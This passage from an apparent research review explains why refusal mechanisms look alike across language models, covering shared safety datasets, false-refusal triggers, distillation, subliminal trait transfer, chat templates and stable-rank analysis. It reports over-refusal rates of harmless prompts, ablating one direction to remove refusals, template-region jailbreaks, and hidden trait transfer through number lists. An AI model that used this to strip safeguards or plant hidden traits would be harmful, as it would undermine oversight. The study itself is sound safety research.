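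The replies also repeat. For WildJailbreak, described in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), GPT-4 wrote 50,050 direct harmful requests and GPT-3.5 wrote a refusal for each. GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open model, then rewrote the requests in disguised forms, and each disguised version was paired with the original request's refusal. This added 82,728 training pairs but no new refusals. WildGuardMix has more varied replies because Rao and colleagues instructed a group of models to refuse or comply with each prompt. However, they built it to train a moderation classifier, and a developer who reuses it for a chat model may keep only the prompts.

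Ai2's documentation for Tülu 3, its 2024 post-training recipe, lists about 11,000 examples from CoCoNot and 50,000 prompts each from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. The preference data includes UltraFeedback prompts. OLMo 2 follows the same recipe, and Olmo 3's mix includes the same three safety datasets. NVIDIA lists the second version of its Aegis dataset, which uses prompts from HH-RLHF, among the safety sources for its Nemotron models. Meta's Llama 2 report lists HH-RLHF as part of the data for its reward models, which score replies during training.

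Reuse is well documented for a few open models but unverified for most of the models in which researchers found similar refusal mechanisms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the safety examples behind their commercial models. They also don't disclose which public datasets they use, if any, or what share of the refusals came from people rather than other models. Developers who release a model's weights rarely disclose this information either. According to the abstract of *WildTeaming at Scale*, safety training data was closed for all frontier models in 2024, including those with open weights.

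Reusing a safety dataset also doesn't guarantee that a model learns to refuse from it. *WildTeaming at Scale* trained the Llama 2 7B base model on a general instruction set from which Ai2 had filtered refusals. The trained model gave harmful answers to 59.1% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test. The figure was 66.0% after adding older public safety sets, including HH-RLHF, but 3.1% after adding WildJailbreak. The paper's explanation is that HH-RLHF ranks pairs of replies, and the better reply in a pair need not be a good refusal. The most widely reused dataset may therefore have been a poor source of shared refusal behaviour, at least when developers train directly on its preferred replies.

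### Models pick up incidental wording

A training example that pairs a harmful request with a refusal doesn't specify which part of the request justified refusing. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the harmless parts. One harmful request in their data concerned breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents. Filing cabinets, documents and the phrase "explain the steps" are harmless, but in training they occur together with a refusal. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers.

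To measure their effect, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep everything else, for example by asking how to retrieve documents from a filing cabinet legally. GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless versions at three increasing distances from the original wording. The test model was a version of Llama 3 8B that others had trained not to refuse. Before fine-tuning, it refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. After fine-tuning on the harmful requests paired with refusals, along with ordinary instructions, it refused 71.4%. It refused 70.6% of the closest paraphrases and 45.4% of the most distant ones. Llama 2 showed a similar decline under another training method, but the original Llama 2 also refused fewer of the distant paraphrases, so the training doesn't account for the whole drop.

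The fine-tuned Llama 2's activations also support this. When it refused an ordinary user question, its activations were closer to those for refusal triggers than when it answered one.

This predicts that models trained on different safety data will wrongly refuse different things. Xue and colleagues used only one set of harmful requests, so the prediction remains an inference for harmful data, but they did vary the harmless data. Llama 3 refused 95.8% of grade-school mathematics problems when the harmless data was about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and 1.0% when it was 248 harmless requests built from the triggers. They counted refusals by keyword, which can misclassify replies but is unlikely to explain so large a difference. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports a similar effect. Llama 2 7B refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks after training on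 only the harmful half of WildJailbreak, and 1.6% after training on all of it. The replies in the training data also matter. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, reduced false refusals by removing the stock refusal sentence from otherwise unchanged safety examples.

False refusals can thus help identify shared training data, but only on prompts similar to the training prompts. Xue and colleagues trained a version of Qwen 2.5 7B on the same data. As with the Llama model, others had already trained it not to refuse. Both models refused more than 99% of harmless requests written to look harmful, which resembled the training examples. The Qwen model refused 30.4% of mathematics problems, which were less like the training examples, about a third of the Llama model's rate.

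### Distillation, from Alpaca to rivals' outputs

Distillation requires only access to another model's replies, not a shared dataset. Stanford's Alpaca (March 2023), an early chat-era example, was a LLaMA 7B model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples written by an OpenAI model. Vicuna followed within weeks, using about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Those conversations included ChatGPT's refusals, and models trained on such data began to decline requests the way ChatGPT did.

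Some developers then filtered the refusals out, either to get a more compliant model or because the refusals were poor training data. Ai2, for example, found that the instruction mix for Tülu 2 contained replies that opened with a refusal and then complied, so *WildTeaming at Scale* removed every example with a refusal keyword before adding new safety data.

By 2025 distillation was routine and partly documented. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes fine-tuning six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced partly with R1. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 reports describe distilling each company's larger models into smaller ones. Ai2 and NVIDIA have used reasoning text from DeepSeek and Qwen models in post-training, so some American open models have Chinese teacher models.

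Companies admit less about distilling commercial rivals' models. In the version of the R1 report published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that its base model's web data could contain text from OpenAI's models but denied adding any deliberately. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said the companies mainly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use. If so, the exchanges may have contained few refusals, and the accusation, even if correct, would be little evidence of where the companies' models got their refusal behaviour.

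### What a student can copy from text

Wording is the easiest thing for a student model to copy from its teacher. Vicuna gives long moral explanations that its base model, LLaMA 1, doesn't, as one would expect from training on ChatGPT conversations. A student can also learn which requests to refuse and which to answer, provided the teacher's replies include enough examples of both.

The filtered Tülu 2 data roughly show how much the refusal examples contribute. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 20.8% of HarmBench requests when trained on the original mix and 59.1% when trained on the filtered one. On the harmful prompts in XSTest, another test set, the refusal rate fell only from 83.0% to 79.5%. The model could evidently refuse the most obvious cases after training on few or no refusals. It may have learned to do this in pretraining, as other base models do, or the keyword filter may have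 missed some refusals.

Vicuna's developers trained it on text from ChatGPT and had no access to ChatGPT's internals, yet ablating a single direction removes Vicuna's refusals. The simple form of the mechanism must have developed inside Vicuna as it learned to reproduce ChatGPT's behaviour. A common teacher can explain why students behave alike, but explaining why their internal directions match also requires similar base representations, unless text can carry information that its readers can't detect.

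### Subliminal learning

Sometimes it can. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from text that has no apparent connection to it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, and several other groups have since repeated the basic experiment, which runs as follows:

1. A chat model receives an instruction to love cats. It is now the teacher.
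2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. This is the student.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat". In one experiment from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a student trained on 25,800 lists named the cat in 87% of its answers. Training changed only a very small set of weights added to that student. When all of the model's weights could change, the figure was 3%.

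#### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix of how strongly each output on the harmless text depends on each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

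$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore always moves either towards the teacher or sideways. If $\Delta$ was a small training step towards loving cats, imitating the teacher's numbers also moves the student towards loving cats, unless $\Delta$ had no effect on those numbers.

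Suppose the models have two weights, the trait (a liking for cats) grows along (1, 1), and the number output depends on the weights as (1, 2). With $\Delta$ = (1, 1), the number outputs differ by 3, and the student moves in proportion to 3 × (1, 2) = (3, 6). This step has an overlap of 9 with (1, 1), so the trait grows. In a student with other starting weights, the number output might also depend on the weights as (1, 2), but the trait might grow along (1, −1). The same step then has an overlap of −3 with the trait's direction, so copying the numbers makes the student like cats slightly less. Without shared starting weights, copying the numbers need not strengthen the trait.

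The result covers one small training step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee alignment over a long training run, once the models have moved away from their starting weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned the digits, and a student with the same starting weights then learned to match only the spare outputs, on images of pure noise. The student classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, where chance is 10%. The gradients for imitating the teacher and for learning digits overlapped very little, with an average cosine below 0.01, but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps. Removing the overlapping part of each step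 brought accuracy back to 10% without harming the imitation.

Blank and colleagues found that a direction in activation space carries the trait in language models. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a fairly constant direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers produces a closely aligned shift in the student. When they removed that direction from the teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. This is relevant to refusal because a refusal direction is the same kind of shift.

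#### Can refusal pass this way?

Refusal is a conditional behaviour and more complex than a preference for an animal. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) showed that a conditional rule can pass subliminally from a teacher model to a student. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student with the same base model, trained only on number lists, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name.

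König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened refusal in two chat models, then trained fresh copies on the weakened models' answers to harmless questions. The copies took on up to 32% of their teacher's loss of refusal in Llama 2 and up to 61% in Qwen 2.5. The study did not compare this with the effect of an unrelated change to the teacher's activations, so some of the loss may not be specific to refusal.

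The channel is also unreliable. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a preference set by an instruction transferred meaningfully in only one of four models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer largely disappears when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differs between training and testing. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. Feng and colleagues have since corrected the paper's separate claim that transfer peaks at an intermediate number of added weights, but the finding about system prompts stands. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that replacing even 5 to 20% of the teacher's text with text from an unbiased model weakens the effect,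 and commercial training mixes are far more diverse than that.

#### Teachers and students from different families

Cloud and colleagues found that traits did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues suggest this is because the trace a trait leaves in number lists is specific to the model that wrote them. When they shifted Qwen towards a trait, it became better at predicting lists it had written under that trait's influence, but the corresponding shift in OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

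*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) went further and argued, too strongly, that the teacher and student must start from the same weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small base models whose starting weights, data or architecture differed in known ways. They counted the runs in which a student preferred the target animal more than every control student did, and measured how much the animal's probability rose in those runs.

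| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
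| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models is real but usually small. In Pythia, the strongest cases often followed training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability. Tang and colleagues got more consistent transfer when students learned from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, and a shared model gave no clear advantage in that setting. But those probabilities include the probabilities of the animal names themselves, such as "bear", and removing the names from a restricted version of this training left almost no transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. A company that collects a rival's replies through a chat interface gets text rather than full probabilities, so the number-list results are a better guide to what its model could inherit.

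Larger effects between model families occur when the teacher writes ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues trace the dispute over these cases to subtle hints of the preference that survive filtering, which human readers and language models can often spot. The student therefore picks up the preference through ordinary copying from poorly filtered text.

Hidden transfer is therefore a plausible explanation for similar refusal mechanisms in models built on the same base model, such as Llama derivatives, but a poor one for similarities between Llama, Gemma and Qwen. If all three were trained on GPT-4's outputs, they could have learned its phrasing and its judgments about particular requests, but very little of its internal structure.

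### Measuring descent from a common teacher

Because developers disclose so little, researchers have tried to infer a model's teachers from its output. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) proposes two measures. One scores how closely a model's responses resemble those of a reference model. The other detects lapses in identity, such as a model naming another company as its developer. Claude, Doubao (ByteDance's model) and Gemini scored low on both.

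Neither measure isolates distillation. Two models can answer alike because they learned from similar web pages, and a model can pick up "I am ChatGPT" from a forum. The paper also found higher scores in base models than in post-trained ones, which fits better with chatbot text in the pretraining data than with deliberate distillation in post-training as the main source of resemblance.

*Who Taught You That?* (2025) addresses the narrower problem of identifying a student model's teacher from a list of candidates. Checking which candidate assigned the highest probability to the student's text proved unreliable. Recurring grammatical templates worked better, so teachers do leave a stylistic signature. The students were small models trained for particular tasks such as summarising. A chat model that learned from several teachers and then had its own preference training would be harder to attribute,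 and a model could copy one teacher's summaries but get its refusals from another source.

### What would count against each route

The reused-data explanation would weaken if models with documented, separate safety data wrongly refused the same harmless requests about as often as models that share data. Researchers would need to test requests close to the training prompts, where Xue and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of shared data is clearest. Repeating a training run with only the safety data changed would most directly test whether the internal direction depends on that data.

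Release dates rule out part of this explanation. Ai2 announced WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix in June 2024, in Dziri's *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (2024), and CoCoNot appeared the following month. All thirteen models in Arditi and colleagues' study were out by April 2024. These three datasets may make later models more alike, but they can't explain why a single direction controlled refusal in those thirteen. Of the six datasets, only HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are older than all thirteen models, and BeaverTails came out only about a week before Llama 2.

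Language models don't seem to need a shared teacher to develop the same kind of refusal mechanism. Llama 2 comes close to having learned from no other chatbot, yet ablating one direction removes most of its refusals. Its pretraining text ends in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and according to Meta's report, human annotators wrote the safety examples for its supervised fine-tuning. Its only documented link to another company's assistant is the HH-RLHF data in its reward models. A shared teacher might still make models more alike in how they word refusals and in exactly what they refuse. The test is whether students of one teacher share more false refusals with each other than with students of another, on prompts that none of them trained on.

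## Similar chat templates

Developers that share no safety examples or teacher model can still format conversations in nearly the same way. Every chat template puts a few fixed tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. If the choice between refusing and answering has to happen at those tokens, refusal will appear at the same point in every model. Because the tokens are the same for every request, activations there may vary along only a few directions, which would make refusal look simple and similar across models.

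### The tokens between request and reply

The template marks the end of the user's message and names the next speaker. Without that boundary, the model might extend the message instead of answering it. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls the fixed tokens after the request the "template region". The table describes this region in words for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reproduces prompts that contain Qwen 2.5's turn markers.

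| Token after the request | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | marker that ends the user's turn | marker that ends the user's turn |
| Second | marker that opens a header | line break |
| Third | the word "assistant" | marker that opens a turn |
| Fourth | marker that closes the header | the word "assistant" |
| Fifth | double line break | line break |

Gemma's format is similar, with "model" in place of "assistant". Llama 2's is shorter, with a closing instruction tag and no speaker's name. Some of the similarity has a common source, since Qwen's format follows one that OpenAI published in 2023. But any developer would need some boundary between the instruction and the reply, so some of it is convergence on an obvious engineering solution.

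The template tokens after the request are a natural place for the refusal decision because, unlike the template tokens before the request, they can draw on everything in it. The decision must also be mostly made by the last of these tokens, because the first words of a reply usually show whether it is a refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) therefore checks whether a model is refusing by generating only the first few tokens of its reply.

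But a template isn't enough to concentrate the refusal decision at one token. Diffusion language models also receive formatted requests, but they fill in the whole reply over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. In two such models, *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found refusal words among the candidates even when the final answer was unsafe. The outcome depended on whether the refusal signal stayed strong until the model finalized the text.

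### Evidence that chat models decide there

Leong and colleagues tested how much six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families depend on the template region. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens. They first looked at attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the last template token, some heads drew much more on the template region and less on the request when the request was harmful than when it was harmless. In one Llama 3 8B example, a head's attention moved from the noun "tea" in the request to the word "assistant" in the template.

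Attention shows where a head gets its information but not whether the decision depends on it. Leong and colleagues therefore replaced the information the last token received from one region with what it received from that region in the matched harmless prompt, and measured how far an internal signal of compliance moved. Replacing the information from the template region in a few heads had a large effect, while doing the same for the request region had much less effect in most models, even across many heads. In a separate test, changing only the template region during the reply made models comply with harmful requests about as often as established jailbreaks did, or more often.

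The decision can still depend on the request, because template tokens contain nothing about harm until the network moves information into them. Exchanging the request region left in place whatever the template tokens had already collected, so the experiment shows the route the information takes but doesn't identify its source.

Models can also refuse at other positions. A harm signal that Leong and colleagues extracted at the end of the template in Llama 3 8B also detected harmful content in the middle of replies. When they used such signals to trigger refusal during the reply, one attack's success rate against Gemma 2 9B fell from 94.3% to 11.9%. Models probably learn to refuse at the usual position because refusals in the training data start with the first word of the reply.

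Reasoning models are a harder test because they write a passage of reasoning between the template and the final answer, so they could postpone deciding whether to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that four such models mostly don't postpone it. A simple classifier used the activation at the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (guessing gives 50%). The word at that position predicted little by itself. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts.

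Ri and colleagues also trained classifiers at positions throughout the prompt. The classifiers predicted the outcome poorly until near the end, where their accuracy rose sharply. This only weakly supports the template view, because the analysis left out the template's fixed text, so the rise may begin in the last words of the request.

### How narrow the channel is

Reblitz-Richardson measured how much room the decision has at the template, using the participation ratio. This estimates how many directions a set of activations really uses. The calculation takes the activations of many prompts at one position and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of their covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of a set of perpendicular axes. The participation ratio is

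$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Suppose the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1. Their sum is 6, which squared is 36. The sum of their squares is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, so the participation ratio is 36/18 = 2. The activations use three axes, but the ratio is below 3 because one axis dominates. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single non-zero one would give 1.

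| Model | Decision token | Content positions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 14.7 | above 40 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | above 33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | above 35 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12.8 | not reported |

Activations in these models have thousands of entries. Those at the content positions use a small part of that space, and those at the decision token use roughly a third or a quarter as much. The four models come from different developers, yet their values differ by less than a factor of two. The exact values depend somewhat on the method. For example, Llama's value rose to about 14 when Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every dimension to have the same variance.

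In the first three models, Reblitz-Richardson used the token before the assistant header rather than the last template token. In Llama's format, that token marks the end of the user's turn. In GPT-OSS, it was the token that ends the prompt.

It is unclear whether the channel's narrowness has anything to do with refusal. A template token is the same in every prompt, while the tokens at content positions vary, which adds variety to the activations. Reblitz-Richardson did not measure the base model with the same template. Equally low values there would mean that the fixed token alone makes the channel narrow.

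A related result suggests that post-training does affect how refusal uses the channel. In the base version of Olmo 3, activations varied about as much along the precursor of the refusal direction as along comparable random directions (37th percentile). In the post-trained model, variation along the refusal direction was in the lowest tenth.

### How the template affects comparisons

Unrelated directions can have a high cosine if they lie in a narrow channel. Random directions in the full activation space are nearly perpendicular, but if both are confined to ten dimensions, their cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. Reblitz-Richardson's simulations at the decision token also produced high cosines by chance. Among pairs of random directions with the same spread as the activations, 5% had cosines above 0.41 in Olmo 3, 0.42 in Qwen and 0.51 in Llama. If a rotation lined up two models'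 narrow channels, a cosine of 0.4 between directions in them could easily be chance. This may be less of a problem for the refusal direction, because it lies along an axis with so little variance.

A diagnostic in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* shows that template tokens can strongly affect a comparison between models. The models had one billion parameters and came from separate pretraining runs on the same data. The rotation between two runs was fitted to activations from 512 instructions at every token position except the first, and about half of those activations came from template tokens. The rotation brought one run's refusal direction to a cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 with the refusal directions of another base model's post-trained variants when the fit included template tokens, but only 0.12 to 0.30 when it excluded them.

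The high figures may be inflated. A rotation can map any single direction onto any other, so a match is informative only if the same rotation must also fit a lot of varied data. Here, half the data came from a few tokens repeated across 512 prompts. If both models separate harmful from harmless prompts at those tokens, a rotation that aligns the two groups across the models will also bring their refusal directions close together.

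But the low figures may understate the similarity, because the refusal directions come from template tokens. Suppose activations have three entries, content tokens vary only in the first two, and the refusal direction lies along the third. Fitting a rotation only to content tokens doesn't constrain the third axis, so the rotation could point it either way. In thousands of dimensions, an unconstrained direction can end up almost anywhere. The drop to 0.12–0.30 could therefore be due to missing data rather than different mechanisms.

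The diagnostic can't distinguish these two effects. Even the lower figures exceed the near-zero cosines measured before rotation, so some of the match remains without template tokens. Still, an alignment figure means little unless researchers state which tokens they used to fit the rotation.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals due to lack of knowledge with refusals for safety within a single model. This allows more direct control for shared wording, using 213 sets of four questions with matched wording. A set might ask for the phone number of a fictional person, which the model can't know, and of a real private person, which it shouldn't reveal. The other two questions are similar but answerable. The study's "shared templates" are these patterns of wording, not chat templates. The chat template was also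 the same within each model, since every activation was taken at the last token of the prompt.

Son and colleagues compared the activations for the two refused questions with those for the two answerable ones. The answerable pair was more alike at every layer in all six models. In Llama 3 8B, its cosine similarity was 0.938, compared with 0.898 for the refused pair. This result doesn't support their conclusion that shared wording does not explain the similarity between the two kinds of refusal. If wording and format produced that similarity, the answerable questions should be at least as alike as the refused ones, which is what the comparison found.

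A fixed token would by itself produce high cosines between whole activations. Suppose two activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), where the 10 comes from the token and the rest from the request. Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, even though the parts that depend on the request point in opposite directions.

Son and colleagues' next measurement is more convincing because it cancels the constant contribution of the fixed token. They subtracted the activation for each answerable question from that for its refused partner and averaged the differences, which gave one direction for each kind of refusal. The two directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Choosing the best layer raises these figures somewhat, but they are well above the chance levels that Reblitz-Richardson found in narrow channels. The two kinds of refusal therefore seem to share something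 beyond the template.

### What a shared position leaves open

The template can explain why researchers find refusal at the same place in the prompt across models. It may also help explain why the mechanisms have a similar form, since a few directions are more likely to control a decision that passes through about ten effective dimensions. Researchers could test this by giving one base model the same safety training under two templates, one with the usual fixed tokens after the request and one with none.

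The template explains less about the layer at which refusal arises, because every layer processes the decision token and the depth of the most effective layer varied widely among Arditi and colleagues' models. It also cannot explain which prompts a model refuses, because the one-billion-parameter models with separate pretraining runs used the same template but failed on different jailbreaks.

A shared position also doesn't determine what information the decision uses. Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 have similarly narrow channels at the decision token, yet refusal draws on broader moral content in Llama than in Olmo.

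## Short, repetitive refusals as a training target

The chat template helps explain where a model decides to refuse, and the opening words of the refusal may help explain why so few directions control that decision. Safety training pairs thousands of requests about unrelated subjects with replies that open in nearly the same way, so the network has to turn very varied input into almost constant output. On this view, training two models to give short, formulaic refusals is enough to produce similar mechanisms, even if their developers share no data, teacher model or template.

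Refusals are repetitive. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared how two chat models began their replies to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies to ordinary instructions and more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

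In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) proposed that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal, so that removing a single direction removes most of it. Labunets later derived how this could happen, starting from the first token of the reply.

### From a repeated first token to a common push

A model has an output vector $w_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. At the decision token, it compares the last layer's activation $h$ with each output vector to get a score, then converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$ that sum to one. If the training example is a refusal that starts with token $r$, training tries to reduce the loss $-\log p_r$. The gradient of that loss, which gives the direction in which changing $h$ would increase it fastest, is

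$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the activation towards the output vector of the refusal token and away from a weighted average of the output vectors of the tokens the model currently predicts. This average depends on the prompt, but if every refusal starts with "I", the push towards the output vector of "I" is the same for all prompts.

Suppose activations have two entries, and the output vectors are (0, 3) for "I", (1, 0) for "Sure" and (−1, 0) for "Here". For one harmful prompt, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "I" 10%. The weighted average of the output vectors is (0.9, 0.3), and the push is (0, 3) − (0.9, 0.3) = (−0.9, 2.7). For another prompt, it gives "Here" 90% and "I" 10%, and the push is (0.9, 2.7). The first entries cancel when the two pushes are averaged, leaving (0, 2.7), which points in the same direction as the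 output vector for "I".

Training on the same first token does not always produce pushes in the same direction. If the output vector for "I" were only (0, 1), the two pushes would be (−0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9), which are perpendicular. The direction of each push would then depend as much on what the model was about to output as on the word it has to learn. Labunets therefore treats concentration as something to measure in a real model rather than a consequence of the formula alone.

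There is a further complication, because training changes weights and affects activations only through them. After one small training step of size $\eta$ on prompt $i$, the activation changes by about

$$-\eta\, J_i J_i^\top g_i$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of how strongly each entry of the activation depends on each weight. This matrix differs between prompts, so pushes that agree at the last layer could disagree in the middle of the network, where intervening on refusal works best. Labunets measured the changes directly by taking one tiny training step on one prompt, recording how the activation moved, and restoring the original weights before the next prompt.

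### Counting directions with stable rank

To measure how concentrated the pushes are, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix $M$ and calculates its stable rank:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $M$, with $\sigma_1$ the largest. Each $\sigma_i^2$ is the part of the rows' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. A stable rank of 1 means every row lies on the same line. In the toy example, the pushes (−0.9, 2.7) and (0.9, 2.7) have a total squared length of 16.2, of which 14.58 lies along the second axis, so their stable rank is 16.2/14.58, or 1.11. The perpendicular pushes have a stable rank of 2.

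The same measure applies to the training targets themselves. Let $E$ be a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per vocabulary token, with a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. Two different columns never have a 1 in the same row, so they are perpendicular, and the squared singular values are simply the number of times each token occurs. These counts add up to the number of refusals $N$, which gives Labunets's lemma:

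$$\mathrm{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $c_k$ is the count of token $k$ and $f_k$ its share of the refusals.

| First tokens of the refusals | Largest share | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| All "I" | 1 | 1 |
| 75% "I", the rest anything else | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Sixteen openings, equally common | 1/16 | 16 |

The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that start with the most common token. If 75 of 100 refusals start with "I", the stable rank is 1.33 whether the other 25 share one opening or have 25 different ones. Adding a few unusual refusals to a uniform dataset therefore barely changes the stable rank. By Zhang and colleagues' count, at least half of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful instructions start with "I", so the stable rank of their first tokens is at most 2.

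The lemma describes targets, and a network could still spread concentrated targets over many directions or combine varied targets into a few. Labunets proves a limit on this for an idealised case in which the gradients at one layer are the gradients at a later layer multiplied by a single invertible matrix. The stable rank can then change by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the matrix's largest stretch divided by its smallest. In a real network each prompt has its own matrix, because attention depends on the input, so the limit is only a guide to what to look for.

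### Tests on OLMo 2 1B

Labunets ran all the tests on the chat version of OLMo 2 1B. This model already has a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning, the stage the derivation covers. The first test compared the model's existing refusal direction with the activation changes caused by single training steps. It used 60 prompts from each of seven sets and three kinds of target reply: the model's refusals, the replies it gave with refusal suppressed, and random English words. At layer 7 of 16, steps towards refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards the other two kinds of reply moved them the opposite way.

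The opposite signs are weak evidence, because moving activations along the refusal direction makes refusal more likely, so a training step towards refusal should tend to move them that way. The degree of alignment is more informative. The main axis of the activation changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, ignoring sign. Random directions in this model's 2,048-dimensional space would give about 0.02, but chance cosines can be much higher in the narrow channel at the decision token. The match is probably real, but it leaves much of the refusal direction unexplained.

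Labunets also compared the variation that remained after subtracting the means. At the last layer, steps towards refusals overlapped more with the refusal subspace than steps towards the other replies did. At layer 7, where the refusal direction has a strong effect, the overlap was lower and depended more on the prompt set than on the kind of reply.

The stable ranks of the activation changes and the refusal residuals agreed closely. Both were about 1 to 3, far below the maximum of 60. The residuals are the activations for harmful prompts minus the average activation for harmless ones, so their low stable rank means that harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in a common way more than they differ from each other. Any property that clearly separates two groups of prompts could give a similar value, so the agreement is consistent with the derivation but doesn't rule out other explanations.

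#### Varying the opening words

The more direct tests varied the refusals. In one, Labunets kept the model's weights fixed and took 80 harmful prompts that the model refused with a reply starting with "I". Each prompt got a new target refusal, drawn at random from a pool of 1 to 16 phrases with different first tokens. As the pool grew, the stable rank of the gradients rose overall at every layer from 7 to 15. At the last layer, it soon levelled off because the model's predictions stayed the same. The stable rank at layer 7 was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high as at the last layer, so the variety in the targets was still present in the gradients after backpropagation through the network.

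In a second test with fixed weights, Labunets selected prompts instead of changing replies. The test used nine sets of 80 refused prompts whose replies in the WildJailbreak data had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. For sets with more varied openings, the refusal residuals had higher stable rank and ablating a single direction affected refusal slightly less. But prompts that receive varied replies may also be more varied themselves, which would raise the stable rank whatever the training target.

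Fine-tuning avoids this problem by keeping the prompts the same. Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, in separate runs with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different refusal openings. The openings were balanced as evenly as possible, but 40 examples don't divide evenly among 16 openings, so the targets in that run had a stable rank of 13.3 instead of 16. Each run stopped at the first checkpoint where the model refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the refusals spread over more directions, mainly in the middle and late layers, and ablating the single averaged direction removed fewer refusals.

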